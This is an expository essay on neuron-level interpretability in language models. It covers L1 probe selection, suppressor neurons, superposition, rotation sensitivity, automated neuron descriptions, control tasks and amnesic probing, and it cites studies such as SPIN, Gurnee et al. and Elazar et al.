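When two neurons are near-duplicates, the one an L1 penalty keeps can depend on which reviews are in the training set. Suppose both neurons have a true correlation of 0.60 with the label. In a sample of 1,000 reviews, the measured correlation will typically be off by about 0.02, so one neuron might get 0.61 and the other 0.59. In the next sample, the order could be reversed. The two classifiers would be about equally accurate, but a person reading them would see different neurons.

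Jiao and colleagues tested how much SPIN's accuracy varies when the training data change. They split the IMDb data in five different ways and ran SPIN on language models already fine-tuned for the task. Average accuracy was 92.86% for DistilBERT, 95.62% for RoBERTa and 94.47% for GPT2, with 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.12 points. Accuracy was very stable, but the paper doesn't report whether the five runs selected the same neurons. With many near-duplicate neurons to choose from, they could have selected quite different ones.

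Blicharz and Grunwald guarded against this by keeping only neurons that appeared in at least 12 of 15 runs. The cutoff makes the list more repeatable but can also discard useful neurons. If two duplicate neurons each appear in about half of the runs, neither reaches 12, and the classifier could lose information that it had in every run.

### Ranking methods on the same two neurons

The table shows how much the choice of ranking method matters. It gives the scores that several methods would assign to P and E, using the rule z = P − E − 1 for methods that need one.

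| Method | P | E |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient of the logit | 1 | −1 |
| Drop in accuracy after shuffling the neuron's values | 50 points | 25 points |
| Accuracy using the neuron alone | 75% | 50% |
| Covariance with the logit | 1 | 0 |
| Difference of class means | 2 | 0 |

The gradient measures how much the logit changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues note that a linear rule's gradient equals its weights, so it gives the suppressor the same importance as the weights do. Gradients are more useful for a network like SIREN's perceptron, which has no single weight for each neuron.

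Shuffling gives each review the neuron value of another, randomly chosen review. This breaks the link between the neuron and everything else, including the noise it was cancelling. Shuffling E therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, and E gets half as much credit as P does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues prove that this method credits suppressors whenever the noise is correlated.

The row for a neuron used alone shows the simplest case of k-sparse probing, which allows a linear classifier at most k nonzero weights. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) uses k-sparse probing to look for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With k = 1, a pure suppressor can't be the best neuron, because it does no better than guessing when used alone. With k = 2, the best pair in the example is P and E, which includes the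 suppressor.

Setting k also gives direct control over the length of the rule, which SPIN's threshold doesn't. But finding the best set is hard because there are about 3 × 10³¹ ways to choose ten feed-forward activations from a single layer of GPT2-XL. Practical searches have to take shortcuts that can affect which neurons they select.

### A comparison of six methods

These rankings can't be checked directly because no one knows which neurons truly represent a given concept, such as nouns. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) tried using agreement between methods instead, reasoning that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several different methods select it.

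They used six methods to rank the neurons of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, three models with twelve layers and 768 hidden-state neurons per layer. For each grammatical or semantic category, such as a part of speech, they collected words that belonged to it and an equal number that didn't. Three of the methods trained a linear probe with an L1, L2 or elastic-net penalty and ranked neurons by absolute weight. A fourth, called Probeless, took the difference between a neuron's average activation on words in the category and its average on other words. The fifth measured how often high activations coincided with the category, and the sixth fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the neurons while adding them one at a time.

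They then compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from layers 1, 6 and 12. The overlap between two lists is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They also measured how well each list matched a consensus ranking that combined the methods. The table shows the results for parts of speech in BERT, along with the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on each method's top neurons, averaged over all layers.

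| Method | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | Average overlap | Match with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (Probeless) | 92% | 96% | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net probe | not given | not given | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 probe | 93% | 96% | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 probe | 95% | 98% | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| High activations | 91% | 95% | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Bell-shaped distribution | not given | not given | 0.086 | 0.169 |
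| Random neurons | 81% | 92% | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The difference of means agreed best with the other methods. Its average overlap of 0.269 means that two lists of 30 neurons would have about 13 in common, compared with about one for random lists. Fan and colleagues' summary that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons holds only for the best-matched pairs. In BERT's first layer, the difference of means shared 66% with the elastic-net probe and 55% with the L1 probe. The L2 probe shared at most 29% with any other method. So even in a favourable case, an L1 probe like SPIN's and a simple comparison of averages disagreed on nearly half of the neurons.

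The L1 probe also did worse in the last layer, with its match to the consensus falling from 0.545 in layer 6 to 0.395 in layer 12. The match for the difference of means fell less, from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues attribute the L1 probe's drop to strong correlations between neurons in the last layer. That fits how the two methods work, since an L1 penalty chooses among near-duplicate neurons, while the difference of means scores each neuron separately.

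But agreement among methods doesn't prove they are right. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could dominate the vote. The L1 and elastic-net probes are closely related and shared up to 64% of their neurons, so part of each probe's score comes from its overlap with the other. A method that found informative neurons the others had missed would get a low score.

In an experiment with a more objective outcome, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*) trained classifiers to distinguish land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the bird. They penalised the classifiers for relying on the background. The penalty required a direction in an image network's internal values (one number per neuron) that represented the background.

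The directions came from a range of methods. At one end was a probe fitted only to predict the background as accurately as possible. With its direction, the classifiers were only about 61 to 63% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off as the direction moved towards the difference of class means. The probe's direction probably did worse because a good detector of the background relies partly on cancelling other variation, so its weights don't point along the change that the background itself causes. The experiment tested whole directions in an image network, not single neurons in a language model, but suppressors cause the same problem in both.

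### Why accuracy is a poor test of a ranking

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a classifier on the top neurons. Fan and colleagues object that the classifier can learn the task itself, so it may do well even if the ranking is poor, and that the test favours rankings that came from a similar classifier. Their results fit both objections. A classifier trained on a hundred random neurons reached 92% accuracy, and the L2 probe had the highest accuracy even though it agreed with the other methods less than the L1 probe did.

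SPIN's test has the same weakness, because Jiao and colleagues use logistic regression both to choose the neurons and to evaluate them. This is reasonable for building a classifier, where accuracy is the goal. But high accuracy doesn't show that the selected neurons are where GPT2-XL represents sentiment, and it doesn't show whether a neuron carries the signal or cancels noise.

Fan and colleagues interpret the high score of random neurons as a sign that the classifier can memorise the task. But if the classifier also does well on new examples, memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the neurons must carry some relevant information. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a classifier could learn which words are usually nouns and recognise them when they appear again. To do this, it would need information from the neurons about particular words, but not about grammar.

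### One set among many

Random neurons scored well both in SPIN's comparison and in this one, which shows that the information is spread widely through the network. These scores alone don't prove that another set of 48 neurons would match the selected ones. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They kept one random neuron from each correlated group in BERT and lost no accuracy on average. Because they chose randomly within each group, many other choices would probably have worked equally well.

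An L1 probe returns only one set of neurons, even when many others would work equally well. If each of 48 selected neurons had just one interchangeable partner, there would be 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, equally good sets.

This isn't a serious problem for someone who wants to know how one finished classifier works, since that classifier does use those 48 neurons and no others. It matters much more for claims about the language model, because being selected doesn't make a neuron special, and neurons left off the list may also contain information about sentiment. Researchers could measure the extent of the problem by deleting the 48 selected neurons from the candidates, running SPIN again, and comparing the accuracy of the new set with that of the old one.

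## Whether a single neuron has a meaning

Premise 4 of the argument for neuron-selection classifiers is that each neuron has a stable meaning that people can name. If this is false, the rule isn't decomposable, and a person who adds up all 48 terms still won't know what they stand for. Some neurons have a fairly clear meaning. The most famous one responds to sentiment, which is also what SPIN's film-review classifiers predict.

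### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network without sentiment labels to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM processes text in order and updates a memory as it goes, which in this network held 4,096 numbers.

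They then took the memory at the end of each review and trained a logistic regression on it with an L1 penalty. One of the 4,096 neurons stood out. A threshold on its value labelled 92.30% of IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the neurons. Fixing the neuron's value also changed what the network wrote. At 1, the network generated lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it mostly generated complaints.

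Radford and colleagues took the small gap in accuracy to mean that this neuron held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training new classifiers on the sentiment neuron alone and on all the other neurons without it.

| Neurons used | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDb |
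|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered performance by at most 0.7 points. On SST, Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 random neurons each, and most of these classifiers outperformed the sentiment neuron. The network therefore stores plenty of information about sentiment elsewhere. But premise 4 requires only that a neuron has a meaning, and other neurons can carry the same information without making that meaning less clear.

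The sentiment neuron's meaning is the label itself, which is a more serious problem for the argument. Like v in the rule z = 10v − 5, the neuron explains very little about why a review got its label.

In transformers, sentiment seems to correspond to a direction, a weighted sum of neurons that can involve every coordinate of a hidden state. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing one such direction from three language models lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier by 5 to 37 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. These drops can't be compared fairly with the much smaller ones in the table, because Donnelly and Roegiest retrained their classifier after deleting the neuron, so other neurons could replace it, whereas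 the 2026 experiment kept the original classifier.

### Three features in two neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of values. (A feature here is a property of the text that a person could recognise.)

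Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B, and must represent praise, weather and cooking. It could use the values below, with both neurons at zero when none of the three is present.

| Feature at this token | A | B | A − B | B − A | A + B − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weather | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the last three columns shows a linear rule that detects one feature. A − B is above 0.5 only for praise, B − A only for weather, and A + B − 1 only for cooking. The two neurons can therefore represent three features, but neither has a single meaning. For example, A is active for both praise and cooking, so the label "praise" would be wrong for cooking.

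The scheme works only if the features rarely occur together, so superposition suits features that are rare or exclude each other. If praise and weather both occurred at one token and their values added up, A and B would both be 1, as they are for cooking.

A neuron that responds to more than one thing also makes a classifier's weights harder to interpret. Suppose neuron A responds to praise and cooking, and neuron B responds to cooking and weather. In a set of reviews that never mention the weather, B is active only for cooking. The rule A − B still gives B a weight of −1, because subtracting B stops cooking from counting as praise. B would then be a suppressor, and a reader couldn't tell from its weight that it also represents weather.

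### Where one neuron was enough

The k-sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained directly test whether a feature has its own neuron. If a probe on one neuron (k = 1) detects the feature well, that neuron may be enough. If accuracy is poor at k = 1 and high at k = 3, the network needs a combination of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used feed-forward activations and first kept only the neurons whose average activations differed most between texts with and without the feature. For small k, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among these neurons. For larger k, they repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

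In early layers, detecting a phrase often took a combination of neurons. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not to either word in other phrases. Many single neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly on the test data. On a much wider range of text, though, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". For "social security", adding the activations of three such neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else observed. Each of the three also responded to other phrases, but they had few of these in common. Two-word phrases suit superposition because only one can end at any given token.

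The best single neurons were mostly in middle layers and responded to the general context of a text. One was active on French, another on code in the programming language Go, and a third on documents from the US patent office. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting the French neuron to zero made the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, 8% worse at predicting French text but barely affected its predictions in other languages. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one neuron made only a 0.2% difference.

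Even these neurons had exceptions. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons were inactive in comments. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score. Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because that requires ruling out every rare trigger.

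A probe may need several neurons to detect a feature even without superposition. A network might detect living female footballers by combining one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays football". A probe limited to one neuron (k = 1) would do badly, but each neuron would have a clear meaning. Such a rule would support the argument for neuron-selection classifiers, because its parts are simpler than the label it predicts.

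### Rotating the hidden state

The case that a single neuron has a meaning is much stronger for feed-forward activations than for hidden-state coordinates. Each feed-forward activation passes through its own nonlinearity, while most steps that use a hidden state first multiply it by a matrix, which mixes all the coordinates.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and praise has the value (2, 0). A later step detects praise with weights (1, 0) and gets 2. If every hidden state is rotated by 45 degrees, praise becomes (1.41, 1.41), and rotating the weights in the same way gives (0.71, 0.71). The result is still 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 2, but praise now involves two coordinates instead of one. If someone rotated all the hidden states of a transformer and adjusted every matrix to match, the model's output would also stay almost exactly the same, although a normalisation step in some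 models limits which rotations work.

The same trick fails for feed-forward activations. Applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the network would compute something different. The LSTM with the sentiment neuron also updates each coordinate of its memory separately, which may help explain why one of them came to track sentiment.

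An L1 probe is sensitive to rotation, while an L2 probe isn't. Suppose the probe for praise has weights of (2, 0) before the rotation and needs (1.41, 1.41) to make the same predictions afterwards. The L1 penalty rises from 2 to about 2.8, while the L2 penalty stays the same.

| | Weights | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| After rotation | (1.41, 1.41) | 2.83 | 4 |

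The L2 penalty is the same in both cases. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves more generally that logistic regression with an L2 penalty gives the same prediction when the training data and the test example are rotated together. This is not true of logistic regression with an L1 penalty. In the example, the old rule now has a larger L1 penalty, so the probe may learn a different one.

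A suitable rotation could turn a sentiment direction spread over all 768 coordinates of a BERT hidden state into a single coordinate. An L1 probe would then find a "sentiment neuron" in the rotated network, even though that network behaves almost exactly like the original, which has no such neuron.

Ng also shows why people use L1 penalties despite this sensitivity. In simulations with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, of which only one was relevant, the L1 version kept its error low while the L2 version's error approached 50%. Ng proves that the number of examples the L1 version needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. These results assume that the label depends on a few coordinates, which is a reasonable guess for feed-forward activations but a less reasonable one for hidden states.

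SPIN mostly avoids this problem, because Jiao and colleagues usually got their best results from feed-forward activations. The problem affects SIREN more, because it probably uses hidden-state coordinates. Jiao and colleagues call the coordinates SIREN selects "safety neurons", but SIREN would select a different set from a rotated copy of the same language model.

Because of the rotation argument, claiming that a hidden-state coordinate has a meaning requires separate evidence, and selection by an L1 probe isn't enough. The argument doesn't prove that these coordinates are meaningless, and Gurnee and colleagues allow that quirks of training may align some features with them.

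### Patterns in a neuron's top examples

The simplest way to describe a neuron is to collect the texts on which its value is highest and look for a pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that this can go badly wrong. They took BERT's last hidden state at the special marker in front of each sentence and looked at the ten sentences with the highest values for each neuron, in four collections of text.

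In a collection of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or bag. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and wrongly concluded that it explained the neuron. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

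Bolukbasi and colleagues also included random directions and random sets of sentences. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The neurons looked no more meaningful than random directions, as expected from the rotation argument for hidden-state coordinates. The patterns arise partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar hidden states, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything.

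### Testing a description by prediction

A better test is whether a description lets someone predict the neuron's values on new text. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) automated this test. GPT-4 received passages with a neuron's value at each token and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". It then predicted the value at each token in other passages, using only the description and the text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

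OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, one of the models that Jiao and colleagues used for SPIN. Someone with a SPIN classifier built on that model's activations could look up the description of every neuron it uses. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, however, and only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had a score of at least 0.8. If the 48 neurons in a short SPIN rule were typical, the chance that at least one had such a score would be only about one in four. Selected neurons may be easier to describe than typical ones, but that would need to be checked.

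Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability* that neurons in one layer scored 0.147 on average in the OpenAI project, while directions optimised to be easy to describe scored 0.718. So the layer contained patterns that people could put into words, but they mostly didn't correspond to single neurons.

Even the best descriptions were unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions of 300 of the 1,700 neurons. They wrote sentences containing words that matched each description, and the neurons were active on only 64% of those words. They also found words that activated each neuron, and only 50% of these matched the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

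A description this inaccurate can still get a high score because OpenAI tested each description on ten passages, five with the neuron's highest values and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but a random passage will almost never contain that year, so the error will rarely affect the score.

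Huang and colleagues also picked the 16 neurons in a layer whose descriptions were closest to a given concept and trained a linear classifier on them to detect the concept. This raised the F1 from 0.56 for a single neuron to 0.73, but a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. The descriptions were therefore little help in choosing the neurons, even though the classifiers worked fairly well.

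Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons affect what GPT-2 XL writes. For example, they would run the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the chosen neurons set to the values they have for the year 2000. If these neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than random ones. Neurons chosen because their values closely tracked the concept did much better, but it took hundreds of them, and they found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

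Descriptions have improved since then. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and report that these score as well as a human expert's on automated measures. They generated 20 candidates per neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's values. OpenAI used the same kind of score, so this method can still miss the errors that Huang and colleagues found.

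### Recent evidence in favour of neurons

The case for neurons has become stronger since 2025. Using an improved method for measuring each neuron's influence, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 feed-forward neurons could reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's subject-verb agreement behavior. Doing the same with sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions meant to be easier to interpret, took about as many features.

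They also studied how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons had a large influence. Using the descriptions from Choi and colleagues, they picked out 23 of these neurons and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

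This is a clear counterexample to the idea that single neurons never matter, but weaker evidence for premise 4. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand for their meaningful descriptions, and the other 234 are also part of the explanation. A small set of neurons can drive an answer even if each one does something else on other texts. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

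Emotion may depend on even fewer neurons. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), setting the top two to four feed-forward neurons in each layer to zero sharply lowered a measure of emotion in the hidden states, and removing up to 128 per layer lowered it only slightly further. A SPIN rule with one neuron per layer could plausibly select neurons like these.

Another approach is to look for meaning in groups. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, recorded feed-forward activations on many tokens and arranged them in a table, A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then approximated the table as a product of two smaller ones:

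A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, made up of a small group of neurons that tend to be active together. Y gives the strength of each feature at each token and can't be negative, so the features can only be added together. Y also shows which tokens activated each feature, which makes the features easier to describe.

The descriptions were tested on sentences written by a language model, five that matched each description and five that were neutral. More than three quarters of the features were more active on the matching sentences. This test is easy to pass, since a feature only has to be slightly more active, but the results were similar to those for publicly available sparse autoencoders.

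Features for the different weekdays share a core group of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. Someone who saw only one core neuron could say at most "some weekday", and would need the rest of that day's group to know which one. SPIN's L1 probes tend to break up such groups, as they do with near-duplicate neurons.

### From one token to a whole review

Almost all of these descriptions are of a neuron's value at a single token, but a SPIN rule usually receives its average over the whole review. The two can be very different. Suppose a neuron has the description "praise for the acting". In a review of 300 tokens, it reaches 6 on the word "superb" and averages 0.1 on the other 299 tokens. Its mean is

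(6 + 299 × 0.1) / 300 = 35.9 / 300 ≈ 0.12

The peak on "superb" supplies 6 of the 35.9, about a sixth. The rest comes from weak activations, which the description may not cover because people write descriptions mainly from a neuron's highest values. The description could therefore be completely accurate about strong activations and still explain little of the number the rule uses.

Averaging across tokens can also hide which features are present when neurons represent them in superposition. In the example with neurons A and B, a review with praise at one token and weather at another has mean values of 0.5 and 0.5. A review with cooking at one token and nothing at the other has the same means. A rule that uses only the averages therefore cannot distinguish the two reviews, even though their values at each token differ.

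Maximum pooling keeps the peak of 6, so a description written for high values applies more directly. But a polysemantic neuron has 300 chances to respond to an unrelated trigger, and one strong response is enough to set the maximum.

Some neurons are well suited to averaging. The French neuron is active throughout a French text, so its average over the text can be interpreted in nearly the same way as its value at one token. Gurnee and colleagues used averages to find it, but they warn that averages can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns. They recorded its value at every token to rule out the second possibility.

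Averages are also harder to manipulate. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, a classifier using the LSTM's final memory fell from 91.76% to 52.17% accuracy. The classifier using averages stayed close to its original 88.03%. However, it spread its weight over more neurons, which makes a rule harder to read.

People could describe the pooled values directly. They would rank whole reviews by a neuron's mean activation, describe the highest ones, and test whether the description predicts which of two new reviews has the higher mean. Some polysemantic neurons might pass this test easily. If a neuron responds to praise and to German compound words, and no review in the data contains German, then "praise" is an accurate description for that classifier. Bolukbasi and colleagues found directions in BERT that tracked a concept in one collection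 of text but not in others. A description that is accurate for film reviews can therefore be wrong when the classifier is used on tweets.

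## Information that can be read and information the model uses

A neuron can have a clear meaning and a large weight in the classifier without affecting what the language model writes. The rule z = 3.0A − 1.5B + 0.2 explains why the classifier called a review positive, because the classifier computed that label from A and B. The rule may explain nothing about how the language model predicts words. Only an experiment can show whether a neuron affects those predictions.

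### A neuron with no outgoing weights

Suppose the value x of one feed-forward neuron in GPT2-XL is 1 on every token of a positive review and 0 on every token of a negative one, but the neuron's outgoing weights, which form its row in W₂, are all zero. The neuron then adds nothing to the hidden state. An L1 probe would probably still select it, and the rule z = 10x − 5 would label every review correctly, but deleting the neuron wouldn't change GPT2-XL's output. Under the Guide Labs conditions, the neuron is native to the classifier's computation but not to the language model's.

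Training is unlikely to produce a neuron like this, but the design of left-to-right models produces something similar. Only the attention step moves information between tokens, and in the last layer the feed-forward step comes after it. The last layer's feed-forward activations at "loved" can therefore affect only the prediction of the next token. When GPT2-XL continues a finished review of 300 tokens, these activations at the first 299 tokens have no effect on the continuation, but SPIN with mean pooling averages over all 300.

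### What a control task rules out

A probe can be accurate partly because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving probes a second task, the control task, with meaningless labels. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 tags, using the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising each word's tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

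| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large perceptron score about equally well on the real tags, but the perceptron can learn almost any labelling of words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. The same caution applies to SIREN's perceptron.

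*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that assigning random tags to words is an unnatural task. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's tag. Random labels also don't transfer directly from words to whole reviews, because the same review rarely appears twice.

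*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control that would carry over better. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls. The average difference in AUROC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For film reviews, researchers could shuffle the labels among reviews of the same film to check that a probe isn't just detecting popular films.

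*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model's internal values encode the property. High selectivity does not show that the model uses this information. The neuron with no outgoing weights would have high selectivity, since it predicts sentiment perfectly and is useless for predicting random labels, but it cannot affect the model's output.

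### Properties that cannot help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that their task doesn't require. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one network on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They trained a second network on an equally large sample of the ordinary data, then probed both for tense on new sentences.

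The probe detected tense with 82.79% accuracy in the network that couldn't use tense and 82.93% in the other. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The results were similar when the probe detected whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When the researchers instead started the same type of network from random word vectors and trained it on the full data, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%.

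The software that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. An artificial task avoids this problem. The researchers trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Probes did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep information its task doesn't require.

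Sentiment in GPT2-XL is a more favourable case, because knowing that a review is positive helps to predict its next words. But a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses the neurons the probe selected.

### Removing a property from BERT

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the language model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's last layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the hidden states, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no new classifier could do much better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

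BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34% | 31.76% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50% | 13.22% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 11.44% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
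| Type of name | 93.53% | 86.09% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of phrase | 85.12% | 59.25% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of phrase | 83.09% | 58.51% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases quite accurately, yet removing this information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, although six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

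The large drops in the table are less reliable because the method removed so much. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from a hidden state with only 768 coordinates. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions with the original method did more damage than removing the property.

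They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, the difference between that label's average hidden state and the average of the rest. Word accuracy was 86.87% after they removed the 12-tag part of speech, 65.39% for the 45-tag version and 79.49% for grammatical relations. When they removed the same number of random directions, accuracy stayed at about 94% each time. BERT therefore does use these properties, but removing the 12-tag version lowered accuracy by about 7 points instead of the original 32. The loss was also very uneven, with accuracy falling by 68 points on words such as "the" and "a" and not changing on verbs.

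Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest phrase boundaries, but the original result for these is fairly convincing because the method tends to remove too much and still did no harm. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and just carry the information along afterwards. In a version of the experiment where BERT couldn't see the word, Elazar and colleagues found that removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers.

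The layer where a probe reads a property best can also differ from the layer where the property matters most to the model. A probe could read the 12-tag part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it hurt performance most at layer 11, by about 41 points. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced another precise removal method, reports the same peak at layer 11 and only mild effects before layer 8, although probes do best in earlier layers. SPIN selects neurons from every layer according to probe weights, so its selection doesn't show where the language model uses sentiment.

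### Changing single neurons

Amnesic probing removes whole directions, while a neuron-selection classifier uses individual neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested ways of ranking neurons for grammatical properties in multilingual BERT in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They compared rankings by probe weight, by a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the neurons, and by the difference between class means, a method they introduced.

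To separate the quality of a ranking from the quality of the classifier that uses it, they first gave each of two classifiers every ranking, including random and reversed ones. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one classifier given a random or reversed ranking could beat the other classifier given its own best ranking. A good classifier can therefore reach high accuracy with a bad ranking of neurons.

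They then changed the neurons' values and let BERT predict the word. In most cases they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without causing more errors. Shifting the neurons' values was much more effective. To change a Spanish word from masculine to feminine, they added to each selected neuron a multiple of the difference between its average feminine and average masculine values. The multiple was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and smaller for lower-ranked ones.

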